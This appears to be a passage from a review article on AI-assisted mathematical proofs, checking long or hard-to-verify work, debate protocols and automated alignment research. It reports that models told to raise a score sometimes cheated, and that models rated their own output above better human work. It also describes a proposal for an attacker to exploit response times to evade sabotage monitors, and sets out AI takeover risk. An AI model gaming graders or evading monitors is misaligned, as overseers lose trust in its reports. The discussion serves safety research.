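The second and third stages use familiar methods, and Naskręcki's project checked them separately in Lean, assuming the bound. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage, which uses long chains of *theta lifts*. These turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another, and the number of lifts in a chain grows like $\sqrt{x}$. Mathematicians therefore understand much less clearly why the bound holds than why it implies the hypothesis.

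Rubinstein's guide to the proof stops at about the same place. He wrote it with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini. It grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) also lists Rubinstein's later 45-page outline of the shortened proof and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola, who identifies the steps he takes on trust.

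Language models drafted much of this material, and the Lean certificate doesn't cover it. A guide could describe a step incorrectly even if the step is correct in the code. The written Navier–Stokes proof similarly differs from its Lean version.

On the day of the release, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them, and put this proof last. At first sight it seemed to him to use the full power of the Langlands program, which links number theory to other fields. A few days later Buzzard said, as McBurnett quotes him, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge can answer questions, which should help, but he has written that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and he released the proof before he had mastered all the mathematics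 in it. Aaronson expects that mathematicians will need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

### The quasi-Riemann proof

AI proofs can be easier to understand than this one. One example is the proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis* in the manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October. This hypothesis is the weaker statement that the nontrivial zeros are at least some fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. In OpenAI's version, every nontrivial zero is within 3/8 of the critical line, so its real part is at most 7/8.

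The practical difference is how accurately one can count primes. There are about $1.8 \times 10^{22}$ primes below $10^{24}$. If we ignore smaller factors, a bound of 7/8 limits the error in the standard estimate to around $10^{21}$, while the full hypothesis limits it to around $10^{12}$. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine for *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker bound.

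Experts unpacked the proof within two weeks, partly because it relied on techniques that Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had pioneered, and both were among those studying it. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It made connections that nobody had noticed but needed no new concepts. Alpöge's proof covers far more ground, and few people are expert in all of it. It also came without a manuscript, so readers had to recover the argument from code before they could judge its ideas.

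### Whether correctness is enough

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *After Math* that a checked proof nobody understands is an answer to a problem but not a solution. They distinguish a *logical* proof, which is a valid chain of deductions that a machine can check, from an *intelligible* proof, which gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, share and use elsewhere. In the past the two usually came together, because nobody could construct a very complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas, but AI can now produce logical proofs that are not intelligible.

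*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* extends its authors' September argument about Navier–Stokes to the new proof. It adds that a proof is special because it gives a reason for belief that doesn't depend on anyone's word, since a reader can in principle go through it alone. Someone who reruns the kernels on Alpöge's code has excellent grounds for believing the theorem, but is trusting software and hasn't followed the argument.

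This difference is real but smaller than it first appears. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians already trust colleagues on results outside their own expertise, and that understanding without correctness isn't enough, since a grand idea with an incomplete proof can hold a field back. Their argument is strongest as a claim about what mathematicians want from a proof, and it gives no reason to doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

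For others, correctness settles that question. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the Quanta writer Konstantin Kakaes expected mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof a day after its release, while looking forward to explanations of its ideas.

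A theorem can also be useful to people who have never seen its proof. Eric Bach showed in 1990 that, if the generalized hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, a standard primality test has to try only the numbers up to $2(\ln n)^2$ to be sure whether $n$ is prime. For a 100-digit number, that is about 106,000 trials. This guarantee no longer depends on an unproved assumption, and a programmer can rely on it without knowing what a theta lift is, although anyone hoping to adapt the proof's method to another problem does need to know.

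Both sides see some value in understanding, and they disagree mainly about whether the problem counts as solved before mathematicians understand the proof. Terence Tao's proposal would make that question less important. In a lecture that summer, *Mathematics in the age of AI*, which McBurnett quotes, he argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for digesting proofs, which means explaining and refereeing them and eventually finding a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". He expects proofs to become abundant, but journals and prizes are set up as if proofs were scarce.

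The work after 20 November fits this description well, and AI did a lot of it. But Tao also finds that AI explains proofs with mixed success, because it spends too long on trivial points and too little on the interesting ones. The First Proof referees had the same complaint about AI proofs.

### Kernels, models and the search

Pandit and colleagues had used the Riemann hypothesis to argue for better language-model verifiers. When the proof came, kernels checked all its steps. Con-leche accepted 1,468,418 definitions and theorems, including the parts of Mathlib that the proof uses. A language model would have had little chance of approving the whole proof. Even a verifier that wrongly rejected one correct item in a million, with independent errors, would reject it 77% of the time.

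The kernels checked only the finished proof. Little is recorded about who or what decided which ideas to pursue during the search. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a timeline from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge says that he steered the work towards the right setting and that Claude then went well beyond him. Torres summarizes Kakaes as saying that the work involved repeated expert guidance over months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

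Anthropic described how copies of Claude refereed each other's work for its August result on the zeros of the zeta function, but the published accounts of the November proof don't describe any such refereeing. No person could have read everything Claude wrote, so Claude probably rejected a great many bad ideas itself before trying to formalize them, but this is a guess. A count of the arguments that Claude approved in prose and then failed to prove in Lean would be much more informative.

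The checking of another manuscript shows more clearly how language models were used. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it. About ninety people and their coding agents then formalized the manuscript in Lean. McBurnett writes that they found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

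This wasn't a hard test of the models, since Masullo himself considered the draft far from ready. But the result fits earlier evidence that models are more useful for finding faults than for certifying that there are none.

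## Hard-to-verify work outside mathematics

The argument for automatic step-level verifiers was about proofs, but most of its premises also hold for scientific papers and research plans. These have no short answer for a program to match, models can write far more of them than experts can read, and the available verifiers may not be good enough. The premise that a piece of work is only as good as its steps holds less well. Papers and plans also have no formal language that defines correctness, so a proof assistant's kernel cannot check them.

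### A proof, a trial and a proposal

In a typical trial of a blood pressure drug, some patients take the drug and others take a placebo. If blood pressure falls further in the drug group, the researchers conclude that the drug works. A checker can redo the statistics from the trial data alone, but needs outside knowledge to decide whether the patients were typical. Researchers can also reach a false conclusion without making a mistake, because at the usual 5% threshold, about one in 20 trials of a useless drug shows a statistically significant difference by chance.

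A single error does less damage to a scientific argument than to a proof. A proof fails if any step it needs is false, but if five separate studies support a conclusion and one turns out to be flawed, the other four still count.

Research proposals are harder to check than either. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) includes an example, written by Claude Opus 4.6, about systems that monitor an AI model for sabotage. Testers usually attack such a system knowing only its design, but a model working inside it could also observe response times, for example. The proposed experiment would measure how much this extra information helps an attacker. A checker can ask whether the experiment would measure that. It is harder to judge whether the answer is worth months of work, because that depends on what future models will be like and what else the researchers could do with the time.

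| | Proof | Scientific argument | Safety research proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a checker isolate the steps? | Yes, though the divisions are somewhat arbitrary | Yes for calculations and single experiments | Yes for the planned experiments, hardly for the reasons to do them |
| Can it judge each step alone? | Yes, given the problem and the earlier results | Sometimes, but often only with outside knowledge | Rarely, because the value lies in the whole plan |
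| Do experts agree? | Usually | Often, once others have repeated the work | Often not |

### Choosing between safety proposals

TASTE tests whether models prefer the same safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The two stages took about ten minutes per proposal, whereas marking one solution for Hard2Verify took two and a half hours.

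Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of others 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for judgments made after discussion in which the researcher also reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues kept these confident judgments if the two proposals' scores were at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

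The estimate of how well people would do on these pairs used each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher who hadn't discussed it with the person who set the label. The higher score went to the labelled winner 77% of the time. A stricter comparison, using only pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83% but covered just 50 pairs.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with so few pairs. The other models all scored within the range of chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do very well on general tasks.

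A perfect judge wouldn't score 100% either, because the labels contain mistakes. The calculation used earlier for the judges of the Open Proof Corpus suggests that each researcher picks the better proposal about 87% of the time, so a judge who always picked it would match about 87% of the labels. But this calculation assumes that one proposal really is better, and recordings of the researchers' discussions suggest that this isn't always so. Baig and colleagues sorted the disagreements by cause:

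- **Reading and knowledge (37%).** Someone misread the proposal, found it confusing, didn't know about earlier work, or was unsure how far it answered the question.
- **Expectations (23%).** The researchers disagreed about facts, such as how well a technique would work on other models.
- **Priorities (21%).** They gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success.
- **Other reasons (19%).**

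More careful checking could resolve most disagreements in the largest group. Resolving disagreements about expectations may require someone to do the research, and checking will not settle differences in priorities.

Some of the models' errors look easier to fix. The models changed their predictions when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order, and they put too much weight on how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If its overall score of 60% comes from the same setup, it got only about four right of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals came from the same question. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Reasoning for longer also helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting.

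A commenter in the online discussion of *TASTE* objected that the researchers could talk to each other before giving their final scores, while the models couldn't. One author accepted that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other. Another commenter thought that the researchers and the models both had too little time to form a considered opinion, and that the models should have been able to search the web.

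*IdeaTaste* (2026) judges AI agents' research proposals against later papers instead of asking experts for scores. The agents read a research area's literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote proposals, which the researchers compared with papers published in that area in 2026. Across 90,000 proposals, the agents fell well short of the human researchers' choices. They were better at finding the directions that people would work on than at turning them into the concrete approaches people used. This kind of test would count an excellent idea against an agent if nobody pursued it in 2026.

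### Research with a score

AI agents do much better when a program can measure the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten problems that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data, tried them on small open models, and used the scores to improve their proposals. They had to reduce each problem without making the model much less capable.

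The agents succeeded on all ten. Anthropic reports that on deception they closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while ideas from experienced human researchers closed 20%. For example, if a model had behaved honestly in 60% of the tests, closing 85% of the gap would raise that to 94%. The best methods also worked on larger models and on benchmarks that the agents hadn't seen, so the agents hadn't just learned the quirks of one test.

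The comparison between the agents and people is partly a comparison of methods. The agents got their result by testing one version after another, which is possible only when each test quickly gives a meaningful score. The proposal about response times has no such score. *TasteVal* (2026) fits this pattern, since it judges choices of experiment by their measured outcomes, and its best model beat the human experts.

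Even a measurable task can go wrong if the measure doesn't capture the goal. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact in which models, told to raise a score, sometimes cheated brazenly, and it was hard to predict when they would. In other cases they misunderstood what the score was supposed to represent. Each run produced a couple of hundred sets of changes in dense jargon, and researchers who looked through them often got the wrong impression of what had happened.

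### Epoch AI's own tasks

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on the kind of work its staff do, which falls between these extremes. Experienced colleagues can usually tell whether a chart or a short article is good enough to publish, but no program can. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks in the October 2026 version of the test, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the marks.

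In November, six models including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra took the test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the standard for an employee on any task. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Graders marked the work by hand. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. If the two versions are comparable, the best average rose by 17 points in under a month.

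Scoring a high average without passing any task is like earning five points out of seven on an olympiad proof for everything except the key lemma. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings.

They also ranked their own output above better human work. A person reading a report can correct for this bias. In training, a judge with this bias would reward a model for writing as it already does and give lower marks to the work it should learn from.

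### Debating the disputed step

Debate is a way to check an argument that is too long for the judge to read. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two models to argue against each other in short statements. A person then decides which model gave the most true and useful information.

Suppose a model defends an argument of 60,000 pages, roughly the length of the written version of the Riemann proof. The model first states what the argument has established by the halfway point. Its opponent chooses the half that it thinks contains an error, and the two repeat this process on that half. After 16 rounds one page is left, and the judge reads only that page. A step-level verifier would have to check all 60,000 pages, and its false alarms would add up. The judge in a debate makes only one decision, but relies on the opponent to find the error.

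Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they require, suggests how much debate could achieve. A judge who can do only a modest amount of work can settle questions in the class NP when a single model presents evidence unopposed. These are questions, such as whether 8,051 has a factor between 2 and 100, where a "yes" has a short proof that can be checked quickly. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

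Questions about games are typical of PSPACE. To say that White can force a win in a game of $n$ moves is to say that

$$\exists x_1 \, \forall x_2 \, \exists x_3 \cdots \; W(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n)$$

or in words, there is a first move for White such that, for every reply by Black, there is a second move for White, and so on, that ends in a win. With 30 possible moves at each turn, a game of 40 moves has about $10^{59}$ possible courses. In a debate, the model that claims White can win chooses White's moves and its opponent chooses Black's. The judge watches one game and checks who won. If both play perfectly, the result shows which of them was right.

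As with claims about all whole numbers, no list of examples could prove that White wins against every reply. The opponent makes up for this by looking for a reply that would refute the claim.

Irving and colleagues tried a simple version of debate with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. This is encouraging, but the debaters could only reveal true information, whereas a debater in an argument about science can also make false claims that the judge cannot check.

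The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited skill. The honest debater might have to simulate a computation with exponentially many steps to win, which no real model could do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, introduces versions of debate in which an honest debater needs only a manageable number of steps, even against a dishonest one with far more computing power.

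### Flaws that nobody can locate

Debates between people exposed a different problem, which Barnes and Christiano call *obfuscated arguments* in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater gives a long argument that contains a flaw, but neither side knows where it is. If one step out of 100 is false and the honest debater has to guess which one, the judge will examine a sound step 99 times out of 100 and side with the wrong debater. Saying that there must be an error somewhere doesn't help, because anyone can say that about a sound argument too.

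For example, suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into a million ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these million statements is false. Fast tests can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, so the opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong but not which range to examine. Here the opponent could show the judge the test, but most claims outside mathematics have no such test.

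Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a protocol that doesn't require the honest debater to find the flaw:

1. The *prover* breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The *estimator* gives a probability that each of them is true.
3. The prover picks one whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

An estimator faced with 100 steps, one of them false, can give each step a 99% chance of being true and still doubt the conclusion. The prover gains only by showing that a particular estimate is wrong, so a confusing argument doesn't help it if it doesn't know where the flaw is either. Under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win this kind of debate with about as much computation as its opponent.

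The most important assumption is that an honest prover has a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in the probabilities. A long chain of steps isn't stable, because small changes in each step's reliability add up. If each step of a 100-step proof is 99.9% reliable instead of 99%, the proof's chance of being sound rises from the 37% calculated earlier to about 90%, so an estimator that can't tell 99% from 99.9% can't judge the conclusion. But if a conclusion holds as long as at least three of five independent studies are right, raising each study's reliability from 90% to 95% raises the conclusion's probability only from 99.1% to 99.9%. The guarantee therefore seems to suit scientific claims with several lines of evidence better than long proofs.

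In a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes admired the formal work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem in practice. The result is a theorem about idealized debaters, and Barnes wanted to see more experiments.

### High scores and real help

Paul Christiano, who pioneered training language models on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks bad grading could have extreme consequences. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*), meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens and nobody could stop them. The reasoning, as Field (2026) explains in *'Sock puppets'*, is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and models are learning to game the grading.

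There is good evidence that models game their graders. The cheating at Arcadia Impact is one example, and generators can exploit graders of written work in the same way. There is much less evidence that a model trained this way would go on to seek control, and the three-year estimate is Christiano's own judgment.

One reply is that better verifiers can narrow the gap between scoring well and being helpful. A grader that catches invented evidence or misread sources makes both less rewarding, and debate or another way of dividing the work could let people check answers they couldn't judge as a whole. This reply is strongest for mistakes that an expert would recognize when shown the right passage, and weaker for a safety proposal whose merits depend on how future models behave, because there may be no passage that reveals the flaw.

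Christiano partly accepts the reply. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarizes his view that better graders and fixes for gaming will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligent systems. Christiano hopes that AI systems will find the solution themselves once they do most AI research.

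People would then have to decide whether to trust safety research done by AI. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that such research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if no AI system sabotages the research. The research has to combine many results into an overall estimate of how safe the next model is. Those results share assumptions and methods, and the agents that produce them share training data and weights. The paper points out that ignoring these connections can make the overall estimate badly wrong even if every individual result is right.

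Suppose five safety tests each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, all five will miss it in about one in 3,000 cases. If half of each test's misses come from a blind spot that all five share, they will all miss it in about one in ten cases.
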